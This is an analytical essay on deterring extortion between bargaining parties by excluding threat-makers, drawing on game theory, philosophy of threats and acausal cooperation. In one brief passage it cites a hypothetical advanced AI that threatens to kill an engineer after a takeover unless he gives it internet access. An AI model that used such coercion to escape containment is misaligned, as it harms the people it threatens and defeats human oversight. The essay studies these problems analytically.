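Exclusion also helps deter bluffs. If Alice never intends to press the button, a refusal costs her nothing, so without exclusion she can profit by threatening anyone who has even a slight chance of paying. If exclusion means that making the threat costs her $400 in trade, she profits on average only if the chance of payment is above two fifths. Baumann mentions a policy of this kind, in which the target punishes a threat even if it is not carried out.

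### How much a threatener has to lose

Baumann argues that groups that make threats put their future trade at risk. If groups divide the whole future in a single bargain, there may be little later trade to lose, but a group that makes threats could still lose its gains from that bargain. In Tomasik's example, the animal welfarists can expect 20 from an all-out contest with the deep ecologists and about 34 from a bargain. By making the threat added to this example earlier, they hoped to get about 42. If the ecologists responded to any threat by ending the talks, the welfarists would get 20 at most, so they would do better to bargain without threats.

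Groups that all want as many resources as possible would have less to lose from exclusion, because they have less to gain from trading with each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that superficial similarity between groups may reduce these gains further. Two people who think worship is supremely important but worship different deities may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist, because no act of worship would satisfy both.

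This weakens the second premise for some of the groups most likely to make threats. A group that always wants more resources has a lot to gain from extortion and may have little to lose from exclusion. It may also be less averse to risk than most people. Baumann thinks making extortion a crime deters it reasonably well, given how averse most people are to risk. But a group that values its thousandth galaxy as much as its first would take any gamble that gained it galaxies on average.

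The prospect of losing trade would not deter a threatener that expected to need no one's cooperation once it had succeeded. Baumann imagines an advanced AI system that needs internet access to take over the world and threatens to kill an engineer after the takeover unless he connects it. Baumann regards this as close to a one-off encounter, in which reputation hardly matters.

A threatener loses more from exclusion if other parties also refuse to trade. Suppose that instead of Bob, Alice faces ten people with $1,000 each. She can destroy any one person's money for $50, and trade with each of them is worth $40 to her. She demands $100 from one of them. If only the target would stop trading with her, she profits on average when the chance of payment is above three fifths. If all ten would stop, she forfeits $400 to gain at most $100, so she always loses money. Baumann similarly argues that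 when targets coordinate perfectly, the threatener has less to gain from each of them but just as much to lose.

People who would never give in to threats may not need exclusion for their own protection, but they still have a reason to support it, because it protects others who might give in. Baumann adds that opposition to extortion as such, rather than to particular threats, can protect people with unusual values. If someone threatened to destroy a thing that only a small group treasured, most people might not care about the thing, but they could still object to the extortion.

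Baumann expects most parties to favour general measures against extortion as long as they don't know whether they will be making threats or receiving them, because extortion is negative-sum and they lose from it on average. A party that becomes confident it will only be the threatener may change its mind. Other parties may prefer to leave the burden of enforcement to someone else, and exclusion fails if too many third parties keep trading with the threatener.

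### Parties that want to cause the harm

So far, pressing the button has cost Alice money. Suppose instead that she would get pleasure from ruining Bob worth $200 to her after all expenses. The cost *c* is then −200. Even if Bob is certain to refuse, she gains $200 by making the threat and carrying it out. The prospect of losing more than $200 in trade would stop her, even though Bob's refusal to pay would not.

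By Elhauge's test, Alice is giving a warning rather than making a threat, because she would press the button even if she could not tell Bob about it. If the rule excluded parties only for making threats, she could press the button without telling Bob and keep her trade. To deter her, the rule must also exclude parties for doing the harm itself.

People with such preferences can do extremely well under some bargaining procedures. Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* examines a proposal for deciding what a very powerful AI system should do. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) In a version based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, delegates negotiate on everyone's behalf. If they fail to agree, a randomly chosen delegate decides everything.

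The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who accepts Cederborg's objection, gives an example in which 1 percent of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else. Suppose hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the talks fail, the other 99 percent have a 99 percent chance of heaven, worth 1, and a 1 percent chance of hell, worth −100. The expected value is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. Giving the 1 percent all resources in return for a promise not to create hell would be worth zero to the other 99 percent, so they would be slightly better off doing that.

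The threat of losing trade would do little to deter the 1 percent here. They can get everything because the procedure gives them a chance to be dictator, and they keep that chance whether or not anyone wants to trade with them. Yudkowsky concludes that bargaining should not start from a random dictator. Changing this disagreement point removes their leverage.

### Whom to exclude, and for what

Exclusion can deter threats only if the parties notice them, which is hard when the extortion is implicit. If Alice has only an even chance of getting caught, her expected loss from forgoing $400 in trade is $200. Making the threat is then worthwhile for her if the chance of payment is above 47 percent, compared with 60 percent if exclusion is certain. The parties might also exclude someone by mistake, and fear of a mistaken exclusion does not deter threats.

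The policy also has to leave people something to gain by not making threats. The hypothetical sadists would use 5 of their 100 galaxies for suffering and demand nothing from their neighbours. If the neighbours refuse to trade with them anyway because of the sadists' values, the sadists have no trade to lose by making a threat. With the payoffs from Alice's original example, threatening to create even more suffering is then worthwhile for them when the chance of payment is above one third. If the neighbours had been willing to trade as long as the sadists made no threats, and this trade had been worth $400 to the sadists, the chance would have had to be above three fifths.

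Excluding a party because of what it values therefore removes one of the few ways to deter it. There may be other reasons for exclusion that don't depend on deterrence. One commenter on Cederborg's post makes a moral argument, asking why the AI proposal should not simply leave out fanatics, whose preferences the commenter considers objectively bad.

The economist George Stigler pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that if the penalty for a minor assault is as severe as the penalty for murder, an attacker has no reason to stop at assault. He called the missing incentive marginal deterrence. A group that has already lost everything because of its values likewise has no reason to make a small threat instead of an enormous one.

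A rule against threat-making value systems, taken literally, has a similar difficulty. It would exclude a group that would make threats whenever it benefited from them, even if the group never found a good opportunity to do so. The group might avoid exclusion by adopting a constraint against using outcomes others consider bad as leverage, if others could verify that the constraint was real. The rule would then give groups a reason to adopt such a constraint before bargaining began. But it would not restrain a group that could not change its values or prove that it had.

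Marginal deterrence is also a problem for rules that exclude parties only for making threats. Suppose that one threat permanently excludes Alice from trade worth $400. She can lose this trade only once, so a second threat is profitable if the chance that Bob pays is above one third. If he pays half the time, a single threat loses her $150 on average, but two threats gain her $100, and each further threat gains her another $250. Permanent exclusion might therefore deter her from making a single threat but not from making many.

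The parties could instead reserve part of the penalty for threats that are carried out. For example, Alice might lose $200 in trade for making a threat and another $200 for carrying it out. A single threat would then be profitable if the chance of Bob paying were above 53 percent, rather than 60 percent, so the policy would be slightly worse at preventing threats. But once Bob had refused, pressing the button would cost Alice $700 instead of $500, which would give her more reason to back down unless she had already bound herself to press it. This change may be worthwhile if most of the harm comes from threats that people carry out.

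Exclusion could also lead threateners to demand more. If exclusion costs Alice $1,000 in trade, a $1,000 demand is never worthwhile. But if she demands $4,000, the threat is worthwhile when the chance of payment is above one third, the same threshold as for the $1,000 demand without exclusion. Bob is less likely to pay $4,000, but he would have $6,000 left if he paid and nothing if the threat were carried out, so *r*₂ is 0.67, which is below Baumann's cut-off. Baumann notes that raising the cost of making threats makes extortion less attractive but might also lead threateners to increase the size of their threats and demands.

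### Whether exclusion costs less than it prevents

Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument that threats are worth preventing, even if doing so has some downsides, applies to any policy that prevents them. It doesn't establish whether exclusion does, or how large its downsides are. A policy that excludes people only for making threats has very small downsides if it deters everyone, because nobody ever has to be excluded. Its main downside comes from those who make threats anyway.

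Suppose Bob would pay half the time. Each threat then costs him $5,500 on average, which is half of the $1,000 payment plus half of the $10,000 he would lose if he refused. Suppose also that excluding a threatener costs him $400 in trade. The policy saves him $5,500 for each person it deters and costs $400 for each person it does not, so it is worthwhile if it deters more than about 7 percent of the people who would otherwise have threatened him.

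The result looks much less favourable if the remaining threateners, having nothing left to lose, make more threats after exclusion. If each makes one more, every failure costs Bob $5,900, and the policy must deter about 52 percent of would-be threateners to be worthwhile. These figures depend on how much damage Alice's button can do and how often Bob pays, but on these figures the trade he gives up may matter less than how threateners behave after he excludes them.

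Under a policy that excludes groups for their values, the other parties lose trade from the start, including trade with groups that would never have threatened anyone. If the excluded groups have nothing further to lose, giving up that trade does not deter threats.

Other ways to reduce the damage from threats may have fewer drawbacks. For example, Baumann suggests holding wealth in forms that a threatener cannot use, such as knowledge. Alice could not extort Bob if all he had was a PhD, even if her button could erase it, because he would have nothing she wanted. But this would be difficult for groups dividing galaxies, because almost anyone could use a galaxy.

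*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes another approach, in which the target adopts a surrogate goal to draw threats away from what it originally cared about. The goal might be to prevent anyone from making a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. If the target refuses a demand and the threatener follows through, the result is an unwanted sphere rather than a disaster. However, the target might still hand over resources to prevent the sphere, which could make the threatener more powerful. Exclusion is meant to make extortion unprofitable, so it could prevent those losses, but it does not make a threat less harmful if someone carries it out. The two measures might therefore work better together.

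Exclusion also requires the parties to shut out a threat-maker after deterrence has failed, even though doing so leaves them worse off. In Tomasik's example, the deep ecologists get about 88 from a bargain without threats. If the animal welfarists threaten them, they get about 82 by giving in. If they end the talks instead, they get at most 80, or 60 if the welfarists carry out the threat. The ecologists would benefit if everyone believed they would exclude a threat-maker, but once someone has threatened them, they are better off giving in.

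## Whether a refusal to deal can be made credible and kept up

Economists would call the ecologists' policy time-inconsistent, because the people who adopt it will later have reason to abandon it. If the welfarists foresee this, they may as well make the threat.

Paying first does not solve the problem. If Bob gives Alice her $1,000, trade with her would still benefit him as much as before, and excluding her would not get his money back.

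### Selten's chain-store game

The economist Reinhard Selten described a game with this structure in 1978, and *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) sets it out in detail. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and in each town one local competitor might open a shop. The competitors decide in turn, and everyone can see what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor stays out, the store earns 5 in that town and the competitor earns 1 by using its money elsewhere. If the competitor enters, each earns 2 if the store accepts this, and both earn nothing if the store starts a price war.

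Selten was writing about business competition, but the ecologists rank their outcomes as the store does. They would most like not to be threatened, then to give in, and last to exclude the welfarists. The welfarists rank theirs as a competitor does, since they do best if their threat works and worst if the ecologists exclude them. We can therefore imagine the ecologists bargaining with 20 groups in turn, each of which decides whether to threaten them.

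The game can be solved by working backward from the last town. If the competitor there enters, the store gets 2 by accepting it and nothing by fighting, and it has no later competitors to deter. It will accept, so the competitor will enter. Since the last competitor will enter whatever happens in town 19, a price war there would not keep it out, and the store accepts entry in town 19 too. The same reasoning applies to town 18, and so on back to the first. All 20 competitors enter, the store never fights, and it earns 40 in total instead of the 100 it would have earned if they had all stayed away.

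Few people would expect a real store to behave like this. Trockel imagines that it fights the first seven competitors and that the next nine then stay out. It earns 45 from those nine towns alone, which is already more than 40. The eighth competitor has just watched seven price wars and has to decide whether to expect another. By Selten's reasoning it should not, and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts 1982) points out that this would be true even if the store had fought every competitor so far.

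A game with only one town has another equilibrium, in which the competitor stays out because it expects a price war. The store loses nothing by planning to fight, because nobody ever tests the plan. However, Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, reject this equilibrium as implausible, because the store would not fight if the competitor did enter. A policy of exclusion is open to the same objection if its supporters seem to lose nothing by it only because it deters everyone.

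Selten's argument works only if there is a last town. Milgrom and Roberts show that a store facing an endless series of competitors could credibly deter them, although many other outcomes would also be possible. This helps groups that expect to keep bargaining indefinitely. If they instead settle the whole future in a single bargain, they are like the store in the last town, with no later opponents to deter.

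Trockel suggests changing the order of decisions. If the store secretly chooses its response before it learns whether the competitor has entered, the competitor can no longer be sure that the store will respond peacefully, and deterrence can be an equilibrium. Trockel argues that choosing early makes no difference to the store, since the choice matters only if the competitor enters. But in Selten's version the store can reconsider after entry, and this chance to reconsider undermines exclusion.

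### Doubt about the refuser's motives

Kreps and Wilson change Selten's game by adding a small chance that the store prefers a price war to accepting a competitor. The store knows whether it does, but competitors have to judge from its behaviour.

Suppose a competitor gains half a unit if the store accepts it and loses half a unit if the store fights, so it enters only if it thinks a fight is at most 50 percent likely. It starts out believing there is a 10 percent chance that the store likes fighting. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, even an ordinary store would fight any entry while five or more towns remained, because one concession would reveal that it was ordinary and everyone else would then enter. With four towns left, the overall chance of a fight is 80 percent, so the competitor stays out. With three left, it falls to 40 percent, and the competitor enters. If the store fights, the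 estimated chance that it likes fighting rises from 10 to 25 percent. If it gives way, Selten's reasoning applies from then on.

Much smaller doubts have nearly the same effect. If a competitor enters because it thinks the chance of a fight is at most 50%, and the store fights, observers must at least double their estimate of the chance that the store likes fighting. Ten doublings would take an estimate of one in a thousand above 100%, so competitors cannot keep testing the store for long. Kreps and Wilson calculate that all competitors stay out while more than ten towns remain.

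A group that excluded threateners on principle, whatever the consequences, would be like the store that likes fighting. Other groups could benefit by behaving in the same way. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (1993) describes a related model by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, in which a few players can only return cooperation for cooperation and betrayal for betrayal, and many others pretend to be like them. The few affect the outcome mainly because others imitate them.

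Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result from a different assumption. Their store always loses by fighting, but competitors suspect that it may be following a fixed rule, such as fighting every time. As this suspicion shrinks towards zero, so does the chance that the store has to fight, but the chance that it deters a competitor does not. Exclusion might likewise deter many threats even if the parties rarely had to apply it.

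These results depend on what people are unsure about. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could get almost any outcome by choosing the initial uncertainty cleverly, and they say that game theory doesn't help in choosing it. They also admit that reputation is powerful in their model because a single concession destroys it. Groups keeping up an exclusion for many generations would have many occasions to make such a concession.

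The number of rounds matters more than the size of the stakes. Kreps and Wilson find that if the game is played more often for proportionately smaller amounts, competitors stay out until almost the end. This suggests dividing territory in many small instalments. With the 10 percent belief used above, threats would appear only in the last three rounds, which is 15 percent of 20 rounds but 0.15 percent of 2,000. This works only if the threatener cannot make a single large demand that covers all the rounds.

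A persistent threatener may have a reputation of its own. In another model by Kreps and Wilson, a single competitor can enter a market repeatedly, and it may be the kind that enters even when a fight is certain. Each side then has a reason to hold out, hoping the other will give in first, and both may lose heavily while they wait.

Suppose that in each period the store loses 1 by fighting and gains 2 if left alone, while the competitor gains or loses one half as before. If each side sees a 10 percent chance that the other will never yield, their formulas imply that an ordinary competitor gives up at once about 76 percent of the time. The store does better because it has more at stake. If the store instead sees a 50 percent chance that the competitor will never yield, the competitor does better, and an ordinary store gives up at once two thirds of the time. Groups that have carried out threats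 in the past might have a similar reputation for never yielding.

By contrast, competitors who each play only once have little reason to pretend to be tougher than they are. A reputation for exclusion should therefore work better against a series of such competitors than against one persistent rival.

### Gauthier on costly policies

Someone might follow through because their reputation will matter in later encounters. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, asks whether following through can be rational even when it no longer brings any benefit.

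In one of his examples, two farmers would both do better if they harvested together. The first farmer's crops will be ready next week, and the second farmer's a week later. The first farmer is moving to Florida after the harvest, so he would gain nothing by returning the second farmer's help. If she knows this, she won't help him, and both will harvest alone.

Gauthier answers that the first farmer should compare keeping his word with how things would have gone if he had never given it. Even after a week's work on his neighbour's crops, he is better off than if he had harvested alone. So it is rational for him to keep his word, and because he knows this, he can give it sincerely.

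Threats fail this test. Suppose two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. One threatens to let it fall apart if the other stops helping, and the other stops anyway. Without the threat, the first farmer would have maintained the lane alone, which she prefers to losing it. Carrying out the threat would leave her worse off than if she had never made it, so it would be irrational. She cannot sincerely threaten to do something she expects to have good reason not to do.

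Gauthier uses "threat" for any conditional commitment to a costly response, which would include exclusion. Under his test, in a single bargain, the ecologists should not exclude the welfarists, because the ecologists would get at most 80 instead of the 82 they could have had without the policy. Alice also should not press her button after Bob refuses, because she would have $9,500 instead of $10,000. If Bob were confident that Alice reasoned this way, he could ignore her threat and would not need to exclude her.

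A general policy can pass the test even when a single threat does not. Gauthier's example is a firm that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices. One act of retaliation may lose money, but the firm should compare how it does with the policy to how it would have done without it. Suppose the ecologists bargain with many groups, all of which would threaten them if they were known to give in. The ecologists gain 6 points for each group the policy deters, since they get 88 instead of 82, and lose 2 for each group they have to exclude. The policy leaves them better off if it deters more than a quarter of the groups. But if excluded groups always carry out their threats, the ecologists lose 22 points for each exclusion, and the policy must deter about 79 percent of the groups.

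The same reasoning can support a policy of extortion. If Alice threatens many people and half of them pay, she gains $250 per threat on average, even though she presses the button whenever someone refuses. Gauthier rules out "apocalyptic" threats, whose failure would harm the threatener more than the whole policy could benefit her. This does not protect the victims of threats like Alice's, which are catastrophic for them but do little harm to the threatener. Gauthier adds that the rational response to a threatener may be a policy of resisting threats, and that threats might be irrational if everyone were fully rational.

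Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, credits the philosopher Joe Mintoff with an objection to the appeal to policies. Suppose the first threat made under a policy fails. The policy has then produced no benefits, and nothing guarantees that it ever will. Someone who foresees this cannot rationally commit to the policy. According to Finkelstein, Gauthier came to accept this objection.

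The objection seems too strong where the parties have good evidence that later benefits are likely. The store in Kreps and Wilson's model has no guarantee of later benefits either, but it fights the first competitor because it expects to gain from keeping the others out. The objection is more serious for parties that face only a few bargains, and refusing in the last one brings no later benefits.

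Finkelstein prefers to compare a threat to a lottery ticket. The prize is successful deterrence, and the price is the loss from carrying out the threat multiplied by the chance of having to do so. Making the threat is rational if the prize is worth more than the price. Gauthier once held a similar view but gave it up, because someone whose threat fails learns that issuing it was a mistake. Exclusion is also harder than the comparison suggests, because someone who loses a lottery has already paid for the ticket, whereas the ecologists must still decide whether to accept the loss from exclusion after deterrence has failed.

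They could avoid this decision by binding themselves in advance, perhaps with the iron-clad contracts that Moorhouse and MacAskill expect. Finkelstein points out that this would show only that setting up the mechanism was rational, not that the later act is. But for deterrence, it is enough that the act will happen. The bigger problem is that threateners could bind themselves too.

### When each side can predict the other

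If Alice can predict that Bob is certain to refuse, she does not threaten him, and both keep their $10,000. But Bob may also be able to predict Alice. If he sees that she has irrevocably committed to pressing the button unless he pays, he must choose between $9,000 and nothing, and he may pay. If both commit without knowing about the other's commitment, she presses the button and both lose.

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann considers the extreme case of agents who can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. Theorists have found a solution for such agents in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Baumann finds no obvious solution for extortion. The target might foresee the threatener's commitment and comply, or the threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, and the two outcomes are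 equally plausible. He is also unsure whether better prediction generally favours threateners or their targets.

When only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor may have the advantage. Baumann reports this argument, using the example of an advanced AI system that predicts humans perfectly but that they cannot predict. A human who firmly decides not to give in to threats can rely on the system to predict this. The system's commitments have less effect, because the human cannot verify them.

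If committing first gives an advantage, both sides have a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo drew attention to such "commitment races" in 2019. Haste is dangerous because a party that binds itself early may not know what others have already committed to, and may not have thought carefully about its own rule. For instance, a group that rushed to adopt exclusion might bind itself to a definition of threats that covered ordinary hard bargaining. It would then have to refuse some deals without good reason.

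It can also be hard to show that a commitment is real. Baumann notes that threateners sometimes carry out part of a threat to prove they are serious, and that targets may announce publicly that they will never give in, so that giving in would damage their credibility. But everyone has a reason to appear committed, whether or not they are, so observers should give weight only to signals that are strong evidence of commitment. It may be very difficult to show commitment to a threat that can be carried out only long after the dispute is over. Excluders would have the same difficulty if most of the trade they were giving up lay in the distant future.

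Exclusion might still help Bob where Alice would not believe a refusal to pay. Suppose that any threat is certain to cost Alice at least $1,000 in trade, even if Bob pays. She then gains nothing by binding herself first. Refusing to pay would cost Bob $9,000 more than paying, but excluding her afterwards would cost him only the trade, which might be worth $400 to him. She should therefore find it easier to believe that he will exclude her than that he will refuse to pay.

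Alice can respond by threatening to press the button unless Bob both pays her and keeps trading with her. Excluding her would then be as bad for him as refusing to pay. People she has not threatened can exclude her more easily, because they would lose only the trade.

### Trading with the outcast

Outsiders may not think that excluding Alice for threatening Bob is worth even the trade they would lose. Exclusion is a public good, since it protects every potential target, including those who do nothing to enforce it. Baumann compares measures against extortion to a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and expects the most vulnerable parties to contribute more.

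In the earlier model, Alice profits from a threat only if *p*, the chance that Bob pays, exceeds a threshold. Losing $1,000 of trade raises that threshold to 1, so she never profits. If outsiders replace half of that trade, she loses only $500 and the threshold falls to (500 + 500)/(1,000 + 500), or two thirds. If they replace all of it, the threshold falls to one third, the same as with no exclusion.

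To see why outsiders might do this, suppose that Alice's $1,000 of trade is spread equally over ten parties, and that each of them also gains $100 by trading with her. Each party that defects by trading with her lowers the threshold by about 7 percentage points. Suppose also that potential threateners' guesses about *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the true value is one half, and that they are equally likely to target any of the ten. A threat then costs its target $5,500 on average, as before. Each defection raises the expected damage by about $367, or $37 for each party. The defector gains $100 and bears $37 of the damage, so it is about $63 better off, while the other nine lose $330 between them.

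The temptation to break ranks and deal with an excluded party may grow as exclusion becomes more effective. If nine parties refuse to deal with Alice, the tenth can ask for much better terms because she has no one else to trade with. With those terms, she also recovers less of what she lost, so a single outsider who demands them weakens deterrence less than several outsiders who compete for her business.

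The other parties could respond with secondary sanctions, refusing to trade with anyone who trades with the outcast. If each of the ten gains $100 from trading with each of the others, a lone defector would lose $900 to gain $100. This should be a powerful deterrent, but it raises the problem of follow-through again. Cutting off the defector costs each of the other nine $100, while the defection costs each only $37. They would cut the defector off only to discourage later defections, and each would prefer to leave it to the rest. They might threaten to exclude anyone who failed to join in, but they would then need a reason to carry out that threat too.

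Secondary sanctions become much less effective as more parties defect. Suppose five of the ten parties keep trading with Alice, and the other five stop trading with those five. Each party enforcing the embargo then has four trading partners and gains $400, while each defector has four partners plus Alice and gains $500, so the embargo hurts the parties that enforce it more than those that ignore it.

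The two sides may also disagree about who made the first threat, as the Americans and Soviets could over Cuba. Each may then believe that it is enforcing the rule against the other, and neither can back down without damaging its reputation for enforcing it. By Elhauge's test, a secondary sanction is a contrived threat, because the coalition would gladly trade with the outsiders if it were not trying to pressure them. The sanction only threatens to withhold something good, so it does not make the coalition's values threat-making in the sense used here. But if the coalition threatened to create something the outsiders considered terrible unless they joined the embargo, it would have to be excluded under its own rule.

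## Exclusion between parties that cannot communicate

Some decision theorists think civilizations can cooperate even if they are so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. Such civilizations cannot watch each other, make offers or walk out of talks, so they cannot use deterrents that others must see, such as price wars and embargoes. If they can cooperate, they too must decide whether to exclude threat-makers, without ever seeing a threat.

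The idea comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that a player should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent, because two players who reason alike will probably choose alike. He called this superrationality. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies it to a universe or multiverse large enough to contain many civilizations that reason as we do. If we take their values into account, that is evidence that they take ours into account, though it does not cause them to, much as you can predict one pocket calculator's answer from another's. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now calls this evidential cooperation in large worlds. According to CLR's *Overview*, it is not one of the centre's current research priorities.

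### Why help a stranger

Oesterheld gives a simplified calculation. Suppose *n* agents with different values always make the same choice. Each can produce a benefit *b*₁ for its own values, or a benefit *b*₂ for each of *k* agents picked at random. If they all help others, each of the *n* helpers has a *k*/*n* chance of picking any given agent, so that agent can expect

*n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b*₂ = *k* × *b*₂.

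Helping others is therefore better whenever *k* × *b*₂ > *b*₁. An agent that could do 10 units of good for its own values, or 4 units for each of three strangers, should help the strangers, because it can expect 12 units from agents it will never meet.

Oesterheld says that perfect correlation is unrealistic. He shows that when two agents can each help the other, helping is worthwhile only if the benefit to the other exceeds *b*₁, the benefit to oneself of not helping, divided by a difference in probabilities. That difference is how much more likely the other agent is to help if one helps than if one does not. If each agent has an 80 percent chance of matching the other's choice, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit to the other must be more than five thirds of the benefit to oneself.

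The calculation also assumes that helping one agent makes no difference to the rest. This is plainly false of sadists and people who abhor suffering. And when agents have different resources and opportunities, "making the same choice" may not mean anything definite. Oesterheld's answer is that they should all maximise the same compromise utility function,

*u*\* = *λ*₁*u*₁ + *λ*₂*u*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*u*ₙ,

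where each *u* measures how well an outcome suits one agent's values and each *λ* is the weight those values get. The form of the function follows from a modest requirement. If every participant likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise should rank it at least as high. Given standard assumptions about rational preferences, only a weighted sum satisfies this. A value system's share is then its weight, and excluding it means setting that weight to zero.

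### Why the weights should not favour oneself

Nothing so far stops each agent from giving its own values most of the weight. Oesterheld argues against this with an example of two agents in similar positions, each of whom will at some point choose between a benefit of 100 for itself and 105 for the other. If both choose to benefit the other, each ends up with 105. But an agent that weights its own values 10 percent more heavily counts its own 100 as 110 and keeps it. If both do this, each ends up with only 100. Oesterheld is moderately confident that every biased compromise loses gains in this way, but he has no proof.

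Oesterheld suggests choosing weights so that everyone expects the same gain from the compromise, perhaps in proportion to the resources they bring. He rejects the simpler method of scaling every value system from 0 to 1 and adding them up, because a millionaire might have to devote half of her resources to a beggar's aims and get little in return, so she would have no reason to join. He also argues that if we use tricks like this to shut others out, we have evidence that others are shutting us out too. This is his reply to those who benefit from the scaling and might hope that she will compromise anyway, on some other terms.

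Dividing gains equally is vulnerable to threats in the same way as Nash's rule, because gains must be measured from some baseline. A value system that would harm others more than itself if there were no compromise can still end up with a larger share.

Oesterheld leaves open which outcome counts as "no compromise". The participants could choose a neutral starting point that ignores any advantage gained by making others worse off, as Gauthier's does for ordinary bargaining. This would remove the reward for threats without excluding anyone, so exclusion would be needed only if it deterred threats that the neutral starting point did not.

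### Whom the compromise can leave out

Ordinary traders ignore people who have nothing to offer. Superrational cooperators have less reason to ignore them, as one of Oesterheld's examples shows. People in a long line each choose between taking $2 for themselves and giving $5 to the person after them. Nobody can repay the person before them, and nobody knows their own position. But someone who gives can expect that the person before them, who reasons in the same way, gave too. Giving is therefore evidence that they will receive $5, which is better than $2.

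If people know their positions, nobody gives, for much the same reason that deterrence fails in Selten's chain-store game. The first person has nobody ahead and keeps the $2. The second, knowing this, expects to receive nothing and keeps it too, as does everyone after them. They would all have done better by committing to give before they learned their positions.

Because the people one helps need not be the ones who help in return, Oesterheld thinks the compromise should be broad. He considers it safe to exclude only agents who do not cooperate superrationally at all. Every superrational cooperator knows that this exclusion will not affect her, so she loses nothing if others adopt it. Stricter exclusions are risky. For example, a player called Dennis might like the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", which would let him alone keep his money. But he likes it because he is Dennis,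 and a player called Dana has an equally good reason to exempt Dana.

The safe exclusion does not keep out people with abhorrent goals. Oesterheld imagines 20 sadists playing a donation game in which the prizes are hours of torturing someone. If their choices correlate strongly enough, each gets more of what he wants by cooperating, although the result is more torture. A decision theory is a method for pursuing goals, and it works equally well for terrible ones.

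Oesterheld does set some conditions for joining. Participants must care about the state of the world and about what happens far away. Others must be able to work out what participants value and help with it, and there must be gains from doing so. Abhorrent goals can easily meet all of these conditions except perhaps the last, which ordinary goals sometimes fail too. For example, a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples have nothing to trade if each has 100 tons of steel. Someone who wanted only suffering would likewise have nothing to trade with someone who wanted only to prevent it. But the sadists who also like monuments could gain a great deal from neighbours who built monuments for them.

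### Could every participant adopt the rule?

Oesterheld's reasoning suggests testing the proposal to exclude threat-makers by asking whether every participant could adopt the rule without favouring its own values. A rule against sadists seems to fail this test, since it would encourage other groups to exclude whomever they find abhorrent. A rule against threat-makers does better at first sight, because it doesn't refer to anyone's goals and anyone able to adopt a constraint against threats can comply with it.

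Superrational agents may have their own reason to comply. In the earlier example where half of all targets pay, a threat gains the threatener $250 on average and costs the target $5,500. Suppose an agent could be in either position, and its decision to make threats is evidence that similar agents will threaten it. Even a weak correlation is then enough reason to refrain, because the agent loses on average if making a threat raises its chance of facing one by more than 250/5,500, or about 4.5 percentage points.

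Among equals, then, people who still make threats probably make choices that do not correlate with the others', so Oesterheld's safe exclusion already covers them. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch about norms among distant civilizations, similarly assumes that anyone who tries to exploit the cooperators automatically drops out of their group.

But civilizations differ in power. Oesterheld imagines one whose advisers want to destroy a primitive neighbour and use its resources. He thinks its leader should refuse if the choices of the two civilizations correlate strongly enough. Neither knows whether a stronger civilization exists, and sparing a weaker one is evidence that a stronger one would do the same. A civilization that knew it was the strongest would not have this reason for mercy, unless it had committed to mercy earlier. It might extort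 everything it could from its neighbours while cooperating sincerely with civilizations it could never reach. That would make it a superrational cooperator, so excluding it goes beyond what Oesterheld considers safe.

People may also adopt the rule for the wrong reason. In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018), which discusses multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), Lukas Gloor uses "superrationalizing" for cases where people think they are following one rule but are guided by another. In his example, the Straightforwardists have aims that most other value systems share. They decide that it is enough to do whatever obviously benefits many value systems, and they expect everyone else to reason as crudely. But crude reasoning attracts them because it happens to suit their aims, and a group with unusual aims has no such motive.

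People who abhor suffering could make the same mistake. They are easy to threaten, so a rule that excludes threat-makers appeals to them. If they would abandon the rule as soon as they stood to gain from threats, their real rule is to exclude whoever frightens them. They should then expect other groups to follow the same rule. A group that valued the survival of life above everything else might exclude anyone who would accept an empty universe to prevent suffering, even if that person had never threatened anyone.

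### Deciding before knowing one's position

A party can guard against this by choosing the rule it would have committed to before learning which side it was on. Decision theorists call this updatelessness. Oesterheld illustrates it with two agents who will each control a machine that makes only one flavour of cake, but who do not yet know which flavour. One agent values strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each will be able to send a given amount of cake to itself, or 20 percent more to the other.

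Suppose that the smaller amount is one cake, that each agent values a cake at 2 if it is their favourite flavour and 1 if it is not, and that the machines turn out to make vanilla. If each agent keeps its own cake, the strawberry lover gets 1 and the vanilla lover gets 2. If each sends its cake to the other, they get 1.2 and 2.4. If all the cake goes to the vanilla lover, he gets 2.2 cakes, worth 4.4, and the strawberry lover gets nothing. Before they know the flavour, each agent's expected value is 1.5 under the first policy, 1.8 under the second and 2.2 under the third. Both would therefore commit to the third, although the one whose favourite isn't made will regret it.

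The same reasoning can support a rule against threats. Someone equally likely to be the threatener or the target loses $2,625 on average from each threat in the example. On these figures, a rule that prevented every threat at no cost would appeal to anyone who thought they had less than about a 96 percent chance of being the threatener. For the same reason, Baumann expects most parties to favour measures against extortion while they don't know which role they will have.

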